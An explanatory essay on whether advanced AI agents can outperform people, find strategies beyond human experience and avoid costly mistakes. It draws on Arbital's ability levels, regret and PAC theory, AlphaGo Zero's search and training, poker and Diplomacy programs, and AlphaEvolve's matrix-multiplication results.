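# Can advanced AI agents find strategies beyond human experience and learn to avoid costly mistakes?

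## What exactly is being claimed?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, which affect what it observes next. Examples include a chess program and software that reads customers' complaints and issues refunds. People who write about very capable agents often make three claims together: the agents will outperform people across cognitive tasks, find strategies that people have not found, and learn to avoid costly mistakes. An agent could satisfy any one of these claims and fail the other two, so good evidence for one may not support the others.

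### The basic terms

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper on accidents in machine learning, uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example, and the same robot can illustrate most of the terms needed here. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "vacuum if there are crumbs ahead, otherwise drive on". Its reward is a number that its designers train it to make large over time. They might give it one point for each mess it clears and minus ten for each vase it breaks. A negative reward is called a penalty. In reinforcement learning, the robot learns by trying actions, and those that lead to more reward become more likely.

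The words "over time" matter because the action that brings the most reward now can lead to a larger loss later. *Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, describes a robot that collects cans and must decide whether to search for one, wait for someone to bring one, or return to base and recharge. Searching brings in more cans but drains the battery, and if the battery runs out, the robot has to be rescued. A policy chosen only to get the next can would eventually leave the robot stranded.

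Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn about them. The cleaning robot cannot discover a better way of mopping if it never varies its stroke, but Amodei and colleagues warn that it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Search means working out the consequences of candidate actions before choosing one. Given a floor plan, the robot can compare a hundred routes and drive only the best, which uses only computing time if the floor plan is accurate. Self-play means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. A robot cleaning alone has no opponent, but if it had to compete to collect crumbs, its designers could train it against a copy that would improve as fast as it did.

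Many current agents are software rather than robots. A language-model agent is a language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next) running in a loop with tools. The model reads the task, writes an instruction to a tool such as a web browser, and reads the result before writing the next instruction. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models in this form. Some tasks involved browsing, running code and handling files, while others had the agent do customer service for an airline, with simulated customers and realistic refunds. The earlier terms still apply: the observations are text, the actions are tool calls, and the policy is whatever the model and its loop do together. The cleaning robot could start from nothing, but a language model has read a large part of what people have written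 before it takes its first action, a difference that will matter below.

### Each claim without the others

An AI agent could outperform people without finding new strategies or avoiding costly mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others wrote Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), around 2016. Its entry on ability levels, *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, gives speed at arithmetic as a case where a computer can beat people by a factor of billions. The computer does this with methods people already had. Similarly, an agent that did every desk job a thousand times faster than people, using only procedures copied from them, would outperform them across cognitive tasks without a single new strategy. It could also wipe the company's database once a year and still be better than people overall.

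An agent also doesn't need to be better than people overall to find a new strategy. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, describes a program from the early 1980s that earned a patent for its design of a three-dimensional silicon chip. A patent requires an invention that is not obvious to a skilled person. It is not evidence that the program was better at engineering than human engineers, and it doesn't show how many useless chips the program proposed. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes more generally how an agent that is less competent than people overall may still surprise them by searching among options that people handle badly.

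An agent can avoid mistakes without finding new strategies. A program that plays perfect noughts and crosses never makes a losing move, but it uses only strategies people already know and plays no better than a ten-year-old who has learned the game.

People usually expect the three together because they think a sufficiently intelligent agent would foresee both the clever move and the disastrous one. That may be true, but it is a prediction about particular agents and their training, and it doesn't follow from the definitions.

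### How much better is "better than people"?

"Better than people" covers a wide range of ability, which Arbital divides into levels. Each level is relative to a domain (a class of problems) and to the people in it. The examples are a decade old but still illustrate the levels well enough.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below human (infrahuman) | Weaker than its operators, though it may surprise them with a move | Chess programs against a master, 1986 |
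| Human-level (par-human) | Wins some and loses some | Chess on a home computer against a strong amateur, 1991 |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally competent people | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess, 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing | Chess, roughly 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far above people, in ways that may shock experts | Go, first signs in 2017 |
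| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Checkers, 2007 |

Chess allows a clean comparison between humans and machines. The essay *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives ratings of about 1500 for an average serious player, 2837 for the best human and 3700 for the best programs. Under the standard rating formula, a gap of 863 points means the program should score more than 99% of the available points against the best human. The same essay calls the comparison murkier in radiology, and most work is more like radiology than chess. The claim of superiority also covers cognitive tasks in general, so no single game can settle it. The extreme case is a superintelligence, which Arbital's *Superintelligent* defines as a system that is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. Even that system would face physical limits on what it could know and do.

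The claim includes the phrase "at least optimal" because of games like noughts and crosses. The nine squares can be filled in at most 362,880 orders, and a person needs only an afternoon to learn the few rules that guarantee a draw. A perfect program therefore always draws with a competent human, which makes its play optimal but not superhuman. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses the term "rich" for domains where more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. Noughts and crosses is not rich, and only rich domains leave room to do better than people.

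The word "efficient" needs the most care because it sounds like a promise about mistakes. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an efficient agent as one that makes no real error, in its beliefs or its actions, that an observer could systematically predict. The observer cannot predict the direction in which the agent's estimates will be off. The agent may well misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but nobody can say beforehand that it will guess 10% too high, just as nobody can reliably say that a heavily traded share is 10% overpriced. For actions, let U be whatever the agent is pursuing. If the observer can think of a policy π₁ with a higher expected U than policy π₀, the observer should presume that the agent will not follow π₀.

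Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* gives the example of two chess engines, one from 1985 and one from 2015. An amateur could notice that the 1985 engine moved its queen more than it needed to win. The same amateur can find no such habit in the 2015 engine, and can explain any of its moves only by saying that it helps the engine win.

Efficiency is always relative to somebody, which explains an apparent disagreement between two Arbital entries. The entry on levels puts chess programs at about the efficient level in 2016, because teams of a human and a machine were starting to lose to machines alone (a note there asks for a citation). The entry on efficiency says programs had not reached the point where every apparent blunder must actually be a good move, but that an ordinary player should treat them as if they had. An engine can be efficient relative to a club player but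 not to a grandmaster with hours to think. It can also be strongly superhuman and still inefficient, if it has odd weak spots that a master can see.

An efficient agent still makes mistakes, but not ones the observer could have predicted. Those mistakes are also measured against U, the agent's own target. If the cleaning robot's reward doesn't include vases, smashing one to save four seconds is not a mistake by that measure, and an efficient robot would smash it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the entry that arguments about superintelligence seldom need to assume efficiency, because the systems people worry about are smarter than humans in some ways and worse in others. He seems right, and for the same reason it would be a mistake to assume efficiency when asking whether a real agent will avoid an accident.

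### What counts as avoiding mistakes?

The claim that an agent "learns to avoid mistakes" could mean that it makes few errors while learning, that it makes few on average after training, or that it makes no serious error even in the worst case. A robot that broke fifty vases in training and none since meets the second standard but not the first. A robot could meet the first without learning anything if it never left its charging dock.

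There is exact mathematics for errors during learning, and it shows that even this one meaning hides several. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, consider an agent that attempts a task in repeated episodes. Write Δₖ for the gap between the expected reward of the best policy and that of the policy the agent uses in episode k. Regret after T episodes is the sum of the gaps:

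R(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

Another measure, N_ε, counts the episodes in which the gap exceeds some tolerance ε. Suppose that over 1,000 episodes one robot loses 10 points in each of ten episodes and nothing in the rest, while another loses 0.1 points in every episode. Both have a regret of 100. With the tolerance at 1 point, the first robot has made ten errors and the second none. Dann and colleagues use the example of a hospital, where the first pattern would mean a few severe complications and the second many mild side effects.

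Dann and colleagues prove that a low-regret algorithm may be as bad as possible infinitely often. For example, a robot could use the worst possible policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers, and the best policy otherwise. After a million episodes it has failed 1,000 times, so its average loss is a thousandth of the maximum and still falling. Its regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, the usual rate for a good algorithm in this setting, but it never stops failing.

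A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee caps N_ε for only one chosen tolerance, with high probability, so an agent can meet it while losing ε/2 in every episode forever. Even for a choice between two slot machines, no algorithm can guarantee both a finite PAC bound at small tolerances and expected regret that grows more slowly than T. To keep expected regret low in every possible case, the algorithm must keep returning to the machine that looks worse, in case it is the better one, and each return may count as an error. Dann and colleagues offer a stronger standard, Uniform-PAC, which caps the errors at every tolerance at once and implies that the agent converges on the best policy with high probability. But Δₖ is still an expected value, and because every episode starts afresh, the framework cannot represent a mistake that ends the series of episodes.

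Most tests measure performance after learning, usually as an average success rate. Rabanser and colleagues object that such a rate treats a harmless formatting slip and a deleted file alike. They propose a safety score that subtracts from 1 the probability of a violation times its average severity. They keep it out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still get a good combined score. The safety score has a milder form of the same problem, since it gives 0.99 both to an agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of tasks and to an agent that commits one of the lowest severity in 4%.

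Worst-case claims need much stronger evidence. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target from American aviation regulators of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. On the larger of their two benchmarks, they ran 165 tasks five times each. If an agent completed all 825 runs without a serious error, that would rule out failure rates above about 0.4% with 95% confidence, even on the generous assumption that the runs were independent. That is still far from showing a rate of one in a billion. The result would also apply only to those tasks. Amodei and colleagues note that habits a robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

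### New to whom?

Novelty can also be divided in two. Boden separates an idea that is new to whoever has it from one that has never occurred in history. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, she observes that a child can come up with something that has been in textbooks for years, and is not necessarily less creative for that. Some of the programs she describes likewise arrived at scientific generalisations that people had first drawn centuries earlier.

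If an agent starts with only the rules of a game, it is easy to show that a strategy is new to the agent, but this is little evidence of whether the agent can go beyond what people know. It is hard to show that an idea is new to a language model, because the idea may be somewhere in the text it learned from. Showing that an idea is new to people requires checking the human record, which is quick for chess openings and slow for mathematics. In either case, the idea must also be good. Boden remarks that a computer can endlessly produce new combinations of familiar ideas, and that the difficulty is in picking out the ones worth keeping.

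Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds a stronger kind of strategy, one that people could not recognise as good even if they saw it beforehand. In its example, someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could have understood a plan to run river water over the walls. They could not have made sense of a drawing of an air conditioner, because it depends on facts about the world that they did not know. An expert can approve a merely new strategy once someone explains it, but not a strategy of this stronger kind, at least until it has worked.

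It is also the hardest of the three to demonstrate, because people are bad at judging what they would have recognised. In an earlier chapter, also titled *Computer Models of Creativity* (1998), Boden notes that even the originator of an idea may not see its value at first, and that scientists argued for years over what the discovery of dinosaurs amounted to. Initial puzzlement is therefore weak evidence. In a fair test, experts would see the plan, with whatever explanation the agent can give, and record their verdict before anyone tries it.

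## How can an agent find a game strategy that no person has played?

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. People have studied the game for thousands of years, so if a program found a good strategy that none of them had played, that would be strong evidence that programs can go beyond human experience. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) puts the number of possible positions at 10¹⁷⁰, far too many for any computer to check. A Go program therefore has to choose which moves to examine, and a move that nobody plays will usually seem not worth examining.

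### Searching with a neural network as guide

Most of the programs in this section come from DeepMind, the AI company that Hassabis runs. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, uses a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. The network takes in a board position and returns a prior and a value. The prior gives each legal move a probability that reflects how promising the move looks before any search. The value estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

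The program then builds a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each reply branches again. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the search as a long series of simulations, each of which works like this:

1. From the root, the program follows the move with the highest score, then the reply with the highest score, and so on until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
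2. The network evaluates that position once, which gives a value for it and priors for the moves that lead on from it.
3. The program goes back up the path, adds one to the visit count of every move on it, and updates each move's average value.

The usual formula for a move's score is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, and P is the network's prior for the move. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the current position, and n is the number that took this move. The designers set the constant c, which controls how much the search explores. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far, while the second term is higher for moves with a high prior that the search has seldom tried. The second term shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows when it tries others, so the search eventually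 tries every move with a prior above zero.

"Eventually" can be a long time. Take an invented position with only two moves, and set c to 1.5. The familiar move has a prior of 0.5 and a value that stays at 0.05, slightly good for the player. The odd move has a prior of 0.0001 and a starting value of 0. At first every simulation goes to the familiar move. After N simulations its exploration term has fallen to about 0.75/√N, while that of the odd move has risen to 0.00015 × √N. The odd move gets its first visit when

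0.00015 × √N > 0.05 + 0.75/√N

which happens after about 121,000 simulations. If the network then gives the new position a value of 0.2, the odd move's score jumps to about 0.23, against 0.05 for the familiar move, and the search now prefers it. The program still wouldn't play it straight away, because in a match it plays the move with the most visits. Even if the value holds at 0.2, the odd move needs roughly another 121,000 simulations to catch up.

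If the odd move's first visit returned −0.1, it would not get a second until the search had run about 4 million simulations. So besides visiting the odd move, the search needs a network that evaluates the resulting position as good, at least roughly. This kind of search tries odd moves much sooner when the familiar ones are failing. If the familiar move had a value of −0.05, the odd move would get its first visit after only about 200 simulations, because its starting value of 0 would be higher.

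### Why training needs noise

Whether 121,000 simulations is a lot depends on whether the agent is playing a match or training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In chess matches, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second and had a minute for each move, so it would reach the odd move in under two seconds. In training, it ran only 800 simulations per move, too few to ever try the odd move.

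The designers therefore add random noise to the priors at the root during training. They draw it from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of probabilities that add up to one. They set its parameter to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, using lower values for games with more legal moves. At values this low, most of the noise lands on a few random moves. If the noise raised the odd move's prior to 0.05 and nothing else in the example changed, the search would first visit that move after about a dozen simulations. Most of these boosts go to bad moves, but the search drops a bad move after a few visits, so they waste few simulations.

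During training, the program also varies its play by picking moves at random in proportion to their visit counts. This means it sometimes tests a move that the search visited relatively few times.

### How the network keeps what the search finds

A lucky find would be of little use if the program needed the same luck in every game. The training loop stores the find in the network. The program plays a game against itself, with a fresh search at every move. For each position it records π, the share of visits that each move received, and z, the final result from the point of view of the player to move. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to reduce

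(z − v)² − Σ π · log p + a small penalty on large weights

where v is the value that the network gave the position, p is the prior it gave each move, and the sum runs over the moves. The first term pulls the values towards the results of actual games. The second pulls the priors towards the visit shares. Suppose noise led the search to the odd move, and the move ended up with 40% of the visits. With a prior of 0.0001 it adds about 3.7 to the second term, and with a prior of 0.4 it would add only 0.37, so training raises the prior. Even a rise to 0.001 would bring the first visit in the earlier example forward from 121,000 simulations to about 2,000, without any noise.

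Search improves the policy because the visit shares take account of what happens several moves ahead. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the visit shares usually select much stronger moves than the raw priors. The network learns to approximate, without searching, the visit shares that took many simulations to produce. The next search uses the improved network, so the same number of simulations produces better visit shares for the network to learn from. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, note that each round brings only a small improvement. But in self-play, the program always has an opponent of its own strength.

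No part of this loop uses human play. The loop doesn't penalize a move for being unusual, except that the move may start with a low prior probability.

### Playing without human games

Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. It played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, with 1,600 simulations for each move, and overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours, it played the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the same time limits, and won 100–0.

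That score does not show that leaving out the human games made AlphaGo Zero stronger, because the program also had a better network. When Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the designs separately, a newer type of network added more than 600 rating points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. For a fairer comparison, they trained a network of the new design to predict expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

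The closest rival was AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and type of network but was also given human games and hand-designed inputs. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. DeepMind trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days on 29 million games. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that it passed Master after 21 days. AlphaGo Zero won their final match 89–11. DeepMind also rated the programs in an internal tournament with five seconds per move.

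| Program | Used human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network with no search | No | 3,055 |

Under the standard Elo formula, the 327-point gap between Zero and Master predicts a score of about 87% for Zero, close to the 89% it achieved. Master also used hand-designed inputs, so even this match doesn't isolate the effect of human games. The result fits the paper's suggestion that human data may impose a ceiling, and it shows that a program can reach this level without human games.

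In the last row, the strongest program's network plays without search and is slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan. Adding search raised its rating by more than 2,100 points, so the finished program depends on search as well as the network to find good moves.

AlphaZero showed that the method also worked for games other than Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, calls it the first program to show that one design can be both general and strong. Over 100 games of chess, it beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, 28 times and drew the other 72. Stockfish searched nearly a thousand times as many positions per second, so AlphaZero won by making better choices about which positions to search. In shogi, AlphaZero won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8 against the champion program Elmo. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each trained player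 could play only one.

### Move 37 and the corner patterns

The best-known example of a new strategy comes from AlphaGo Lee, which had learned from human games. In the second game against Lee Sedol, its 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, reproduces an account by David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers. Go players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some viewers thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot recalls that he and his colleagues, watching in London, spent the next hour or two trying to work out what the plan might be. According to Hassabis, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about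 a hundred moves later, and AlphaGo won.

The experts' reactions are good evidence that the move was new, because they came before anyone knew the result. The evidence that the move was valuable is weaker, because it comes mostly from people at DeepMind and no one can tell from a single game how much one move contributed. Measuring that would require playing on from the same position many times, with and without the move. Silver says that players now consider the move reasonable, so people could understand it once they had seen it, even though they hadn't thought of it.

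AlphaGo Zero provides a fuller record, because DeepMind tracked which moves it favoured throughout training. Go players learn joseki, standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board. AlphaGo Zero trained without any human games, but it came to play the same sequences. After 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move. By 47 hours it favoured a corner invasion that professionals often play, and it later switched to a variation that nobody had known. Silver has since said that the program found all the joseki people play, and that top players now study the ones it invented. The published timeline dates the discovery of only five human sequences.

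The rediscoveries matter as much as the new variation because they show that training can find strategies people already have good reason to trust, without copying people. This makes the program's later departures from human play more credible, though they may not be improvements. How often a program plays a sequence against itself shows what works against that program at that stage of its training, which may not be what works best against all opponents.

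AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but the program learned them only late in training.

### Training more or searching more

Training and search both use computing power, and more of one can partly replace the other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. He used his own version of AlphaZero to train about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and played the snapshots against one another. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let him cut search compute about fifteenfold at the same playing strength, until the search was down to a single position.

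Such a trade may be possible because training raises the priors of good moves in the guided search formula, so the search needs fewer simulations to reach them. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. He attributes the result to search only having to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

Jones also found that, over the range where extra compute helped in Hex, a tenfold increase in training compute was worth about 500 rating points, and a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. He points out that the same two-thirds figure results if each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. If Hex worked this way, more compute would just mean more strategies to choose from, and the better player would be the one that had happened on the best of them.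 Jones treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games. He also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that a model had found a key insight, and saw none.

Jones studied one game with very simple rules, on boards small enough for an existing program to play perfectly, and measured how strong the agents were rather than whether their strategies were new. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago, another small board game, but says they may not carry over to Go, chess or shogi. If they did, DeepMind could have made its programs stronger with the same training time by using networks up to a hundred times larger.

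### When the opponent's cards are hidden

In Go, both players see the whole board, so it makes sense to ask what a position is worth. In poker, the value of a bet depends on which other hands the player would bet the same way. If a player makes huge bets only with the best hand, opponents will always fold. A good poker strategy therefore has to mix its actions, and the agent has to find the right mixture.

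Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm for two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, beat top professionals in 2017. It developed its strategy largely by playing against itself. At each decision, it kept a running total of how much better the other actions would have done, and it shifted towards the actions with the highest totals. This method differs from AlphaGo's, but it can also settle on actions that people avoid.

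Libratus made oversized bets. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Brown says that a person facing a $100 pot would usually bet between $25 and $100, or perhaps $150 if feeling adventurous. Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000. Opponents with the second-best possible hand would spend five minutes wondering whether it was bluffing. They still lost, even though they received a log of all the program's hands at the end of each day, which should have been a large advantage.

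A simplified case shows why such a bet can be right. Suppose the pot is $200, and the bettor holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. If the bettor bluffs too often, the opponent profits by calling every time. The opponent does equally well by calling or folding when the bettor makes B/(200 + B) bluffs for every strong hand, where B is the size of the bet. That is one bluff for every three strong hands with a bet of $100, and almost one for every strong hand with a bet of $10,000. The extra bluffs raise the bettor's average winnings per strong hand from about $267 with the small bet to $396 with the large one. The advantage disappears if the bettor gets the mixture wrong, or if the opponent might hold the better hand.

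Poker players already knew about oversized bets. Brown says good players ignored them because they associated such bets with bad players, who went all-in for no reason. The new part was knowing when to make these bets and with what balance of hands. Brown also says the tactic has become much more popular in high-stakes games, though this is a developer's impression, not a measurement.

People may also have considered a strategy and rejected it because they disliked the risk. Dharna and colleagues give the example of Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk to each other. When it played Germany, traditionally a land power, it built fleets and left its western border open to France. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a related program, thinks he would probably score better on average if he copied this. He still doesn't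 use the full opening, because he hates throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. Diplodocus's training rewarded high average results, so it used the opening despite the risk.

### Are the strategies new, and are they any good?

Most of the evidence so far consists of match results and experts' impressions. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how superhuman Go programs affected human players, using more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the estimated chance of winning after the player's choice with the chance after the program's own choice. After superhuman programs appeared, players made better decisions and more moves that had not been seen before in the record, and novelty became more closely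 associated with quality.

This is much better evidence than a few famous moves, but it only compares before and after, with no group of professionals who were kept away from the programs. The study also judged play using a program of the kind that players were learning from, so a professional who had memorised the openings that program rates highly would score well without understanding them. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programs' ideas were useful to people than that people came to understand them.

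In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters. AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and they first looked for patterns in those numbers that separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from the lines it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept. To check that a concept was useful, they tried to teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero using example positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

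To check for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In one of the later layers, the positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, against 7,857 for those from human games. The researchers kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from human games, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after earlier filtering. The test is ingenious but indirect, because it measures how AlphaZero's network represents human games. A concept could pass even if a player had written about it decades ago.

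Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one solved only one more puzzle than before. The puzzles before and after were different, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty may have varied. Some of the gain may also have come from practice, because there was no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary puzzles in between. The researchers did run a similar control with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned less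 from random positions than from examples of a concept. Finally, a "correct" answer meant AlphaZero's move, so a player could improve by learning to predict AlphaZero's moves.

In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster would have chosen in the first place. This provoked the pawn into advancing, which left a weakness near the enemy king. In one line of play, that weakness made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Players have long used bishops to provoke pawns, but the researchers thought the connection to a queen sacrifice with slow, positional benefits might be new. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained why it worked. So at least some of what AlphaZero found is outside normal human practice, but a strong player can understand it once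 it is explained.

### What a game supplies

All these programs had help from the rules of the game. AlphaZero started without any human games, but it knew the rules perfectly and used them to work out which position each move would lead to. A simulation 20 moves deep was therefore as accurate about the board as one that was one move deep. An agent that handles customers' complaints has no such rules for what a customer will do next. If it relied on a guess, the errors would build up as it looked further ahead, and a strange plan might look good only because the guess was wrong.

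An agent can also restart a game without lasting consequences. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, and the early ones were close to random. The noise in the priors made it try moves that its network rated as bad, but at worst it lost a game against itself. An airline can't let an agent issue refunds at random to see which ones work out, and it can't recreate the same situation with the same customer for a second attempt.

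Finally, every game ends with an undisputed score that takes almost no computation. The training loop depends on this, because the result z corrects the network when it misjudges an unfamiliar position. Hassabis argues that true invention would require an AI system to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just find a new strategy for it. No rule exists for scoring such an invention, and it took people a very long time to find out how good Go was.

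## Have agents found new results in mathematics, science and engineering?

Some problems outside games can also be scored objectively. A computer can check almost instantly whether a formula for multiplying grids of numbers is correct, and it can time a program to see whether it has become faster. Most of the new results that agents have produced so far come from problems with a verifier, a procedure that checks proposed solutions automatically.

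### A language model, a verifier and a database

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a DeepMind system that improves computer programs. A person supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a function that scores any program the system produces. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an earlier program from a database, along with a few others to serve as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
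2. A language model suggests changes to the code.
3. The verifier runs the changed program and scores it. It can start with cheap tests, so that bad programs fail early.
4. If the program is promising, AlphaEvolve adds it to the database, where it can become the starting point for later changes.

Hassabis compares AlphaEvolve's search to AlphaGo's search for moves. In both, a neural network suggests promising options and a separate process evaluates them. But AlphaGo Zero stored what it found by adjusting its network, while AlphaEvolve stores its results in a database and leaves the language model unchanged. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaEvolve also starts with the human knowledge in its language model.

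An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, used the same approach on functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from its language model. AlphaEvolve can work on hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of suggestions. The program it improves can be the answer to the problem or a program that searches for the answer. AlphaEvolve got its best-known result by improving a search program.

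### One multiplication fewer

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 numbers in the answer. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers (numbers that may include the square root of −1). Novikov and colleagues call it the first improvement on Strassen's method for this case in 56 years.

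Such a method forms 48 products, each of a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix and a weighted sum of entries from the second. Each entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of the products. If u, v and w are the weights, the method is correct when

u₁ᵢ·v₁ⱼ·w₁ₖ + … + u₄₈ᵢ·v₄₈ⱼ·w₄₈ₖ = Tᵢⱼₖ

for every i, j and k from 1 to 16. Tᵢⱼₖ is 1 if entry k of the answer should contain the product of entry i of the first matrix and entry j of the second, and 0 otherwise. That makes 4,096 equations in 2,304 unknown weights. Finding the weights is very hard, but a computer can check a proposed set of them at once.

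The saving grows with matrix size because the method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, repeating the method five times takes about 255 million multiplications, 10% fewer than the 282 million needed with Strassen's. But the weights were complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers normally takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so the method didn't help with matrices of ordinary numbers.

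Other researchers soon fixed this. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) appeared the month after AlphaEvolve. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, such as additions, that works in any number system that allows division by 2. People therefore understood the discovery well enough to improve it.

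AlphaEvolve has matched the best known results in mathematics more often than it has beaten them. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that, across 54 sizes of matrix multiplication, it improved on the best known method for 14 and matched it for 38. Novikov and colleagues also tested it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them, many of which may have no better answer, and beat it on about 20%. In engineering, AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres and sped up the training of the language model it runs on.

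Mathematicians also study how the number of operations needed to multiply two N×N matrices grows as N becomes very large. If it grows roughly as N to the power ω, AlphaEvolve's method for 4×4 matrices shows that ω is at most about 2.792. Theorists already had a bound of 2.371339 from indirect methods. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, reduced it to 2.371177. An optimization program that the researchers designed achieved about 60% of the reduction, and AlphaEvolve achieved the rest by improving that program. Both relied on a theorem that turns any valid solution of a certain optimization problem into a bound on ω. AlphaEvolve made this progress within a framework that people had built over 40 years.

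### Letting the agent plan its own search

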